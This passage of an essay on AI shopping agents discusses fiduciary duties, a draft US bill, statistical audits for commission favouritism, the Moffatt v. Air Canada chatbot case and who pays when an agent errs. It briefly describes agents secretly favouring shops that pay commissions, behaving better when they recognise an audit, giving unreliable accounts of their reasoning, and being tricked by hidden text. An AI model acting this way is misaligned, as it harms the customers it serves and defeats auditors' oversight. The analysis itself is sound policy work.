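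Robin Berjon, a specialist in web standards, made a similar argument about browsers in *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents* in 2021. The web's main standards body, W3C, lists four duties of this kind in its privacy principles, which Berjon helped to edit. Applied to a shopping agent, they would mean roughly this:

- Protection: the agent actively guards the customer's data, for instance against a site that tries to track her.
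- Discretion: it tells the airline when she needs to arrive, but not that she has a job interview.
- Honesty: it tells her what she would want to know, such as that a seller is paying for its place in the results.
- Loyalty: it puts her interests before those of the company that made it.

Warner's draft covers protection, discretion and loyalty quite fully but is weaker on honesty. The agent would have to keep records of its actions and show them to the customer on request. But a customer who doesn't suspect a commission has no reason to ask, and the draft has no separate duty to disclose one.

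In the earlier kettle example, the provider earned 60p when its agent picked one shop over another. Both shops charged the same price, so the provider could say that it hadn't benefited at the customer's expense. A duty to disclose the 60p would be easier to apply than a duty to prove that the payment hadn't influenced the choice. But the experiments with sponsored books suggest that disclosure alone does little to protect people.

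It is unclear whether the duties would also cover a company's own assistant. Goodman reads the draft as requiring Alexa to act in the consumer's interests when it shops on Amazon. But the duties apply to software that a user has authorised to act on her behalf, and Amazon could argue that its assistant acts for Amazon, like a member of its sales staff. Customers might at least benefit if Amazon told them this.

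### Why loyalty is hard to enforce

An agent that makes a bad choice may be disloyal or merely mistaken. If it books a more expensive hotel because it infers that the customer values a quiet street, an investigator may not be able to tell whether it acted for that reason or to favour the hotel. Goodman adds that people's preferences conflict and that a model's account of its reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it acted. She also doubts that the FTC is as independent as the draft assumes, since the Supreme Court in 2026 upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners.

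Investigators could avoid some of this difficulty by studying many choices instead of one. An auditor could give an agent 1,000 purchases in which two shops offer the same kettle at the same price, and randomly vary which shop is listed first and which pays a commission. An agent that ignored the commission would choose the paying shop about 500 times, and in 95 percent of such tests the count would fall between about 469 and 531. A count of 600 would be very strong evidence of favouritism, even if each choice looked reasonable on its own.

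The draft suits this method fairly well, because it would hold a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. The FTC would also have to count each affected customer as a separate violation when it set a fine, so even commissions of 60p could lead to a very large fine. However, an auditor would need the provider's help to vary the commissions, and a provider might recognise the test and behave better during it. The method also wouldn't show whether a particular customer had lost money because of a disloyal choice.

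### A company answers for its own assistant

Most mistakes are unrelated to loyalty. The best-known case about a mistake by a company's assistant is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after the trip.

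Air Canada refused to pay and in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

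The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The airline chose the chatbot, could test it and benefited from needing fewer staff. If the assistant in the cancelled-flight example told the customer that a voucher was her only option, she could make a similar argument for a refund, and she would know whom to complain to.

### When the customer's own agent buys the wrong thing

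Suppose the customer asks her own agent for a Thursday flight and it buys a non-refundable £300 ticket for Friday. The airline has sold what the agent ordered, so the reasoning in Moffatt doesn't help her.

Electronic transactions law will often hold her to the purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The law treats the software as its user's tool. A federal law from 2000 also recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Lawmakers wrote these rules when most such software followed fixed instructions, so it is less clear that they should apply when a model misreads "Thursday". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill doesn't resolve when an agent can bind its user.

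The state laws let a person cancel a purchase if she made a mistake in dealing with a company's automated system and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. But the rule covers errors made by "the individual", and here her agent made the error. An airline could also avoid the rule by adding a confirmation step, even if the agent clicked through it.

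A United Nations model law from 2024 has a more suitable test. A seller couldn't rely on an automated action that the buyer had no reason to expect if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. That might protect a household whose agent ordered 100 kettles. It wouldn't help with the Friday ticket, because the order would look normal to the airline. Countries also have to adopt the model law before it has any effect.

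Ordinary consumer rights may be more useful. In the EU and the UK, a shopper can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so if her agent orders the wrong kettle, she loses little more than the postage. This right doesn't cover flights. US airlines must offer a free 24-hour cancellation or hold, but only on bookings made at least a week before departure. Card protections mainly cover payments the customer didn't authorise, and a bank may argue that she authorised the agent when she gave it her card.

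She could try to recover the money from the provider, but its terms may limit what she gets. In 2025, OpenAI warned users in its standard terms outside Europe that its output might be wrong, and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore claim at most $240. Consumer law sometimes overrides such caps.

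The table gives the most likely starting point for deciding who answers for several mistakes. Courts have decided few cases about customers' own agents, so they could well reach different results.

| What went wrong | Company's assistant | Customer's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| The company's system gave a false fare rule | Company pays | Company pays, if the customer can show what its tool returned |
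| The model misread a correct rule | Company pays | Customer pays first, then may claim from the provider |
| The customer's request was vague | Customer pays, unless the assistant should have asked | Customer pays, unless the agent should have asked |
| Hidden text tricked the AI | Company probably pays | Customer pays first, then may claim from the provider or the attacker |

Vague requests may cause the most disputes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than she expected. The firm finds nothing in the bill that divides such losses among customers, sellers, platforms and providers. Warner's draft would set up a working group on agents' mistakes to prevent harm to "businesses and the Government", but that provision doesn't mention harm to customers.

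There are good reasons to put more of the loss on providers. They can correct a fault for all their customers at once and spread the cost of mistakes across subscriptions, while a customer can only watch her own agent more closely. But if providers had to pay for every purchase a customer regretted, they would charge more or ask for so many confirmations that the agent saved little time. Some customers would also blame the agent when they had simply changed their minds.

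Under European payment law, if a customer uses an outside firm to start payments and one goes out without her authorisation, her bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next working day. The bank then recovers the money from the firm if the firm was responsible. A similar rule for agents could make the provider refund any purchase outside the limits the customer had set, such as a price, a date or a list of shops. The provider could then claim the money back from a shop whose tool had returned false information. The customer would remain responsible for purchases within the limits, so she would have a reason to set them carefully.

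The rule would depend on records of what the customer asked for, the limits she set, what the shop's tool returned and what she approved. It would do little for a customer who runs her own agent, because she would be her own provider and would have nobody to claim from unless the shop was at fault.
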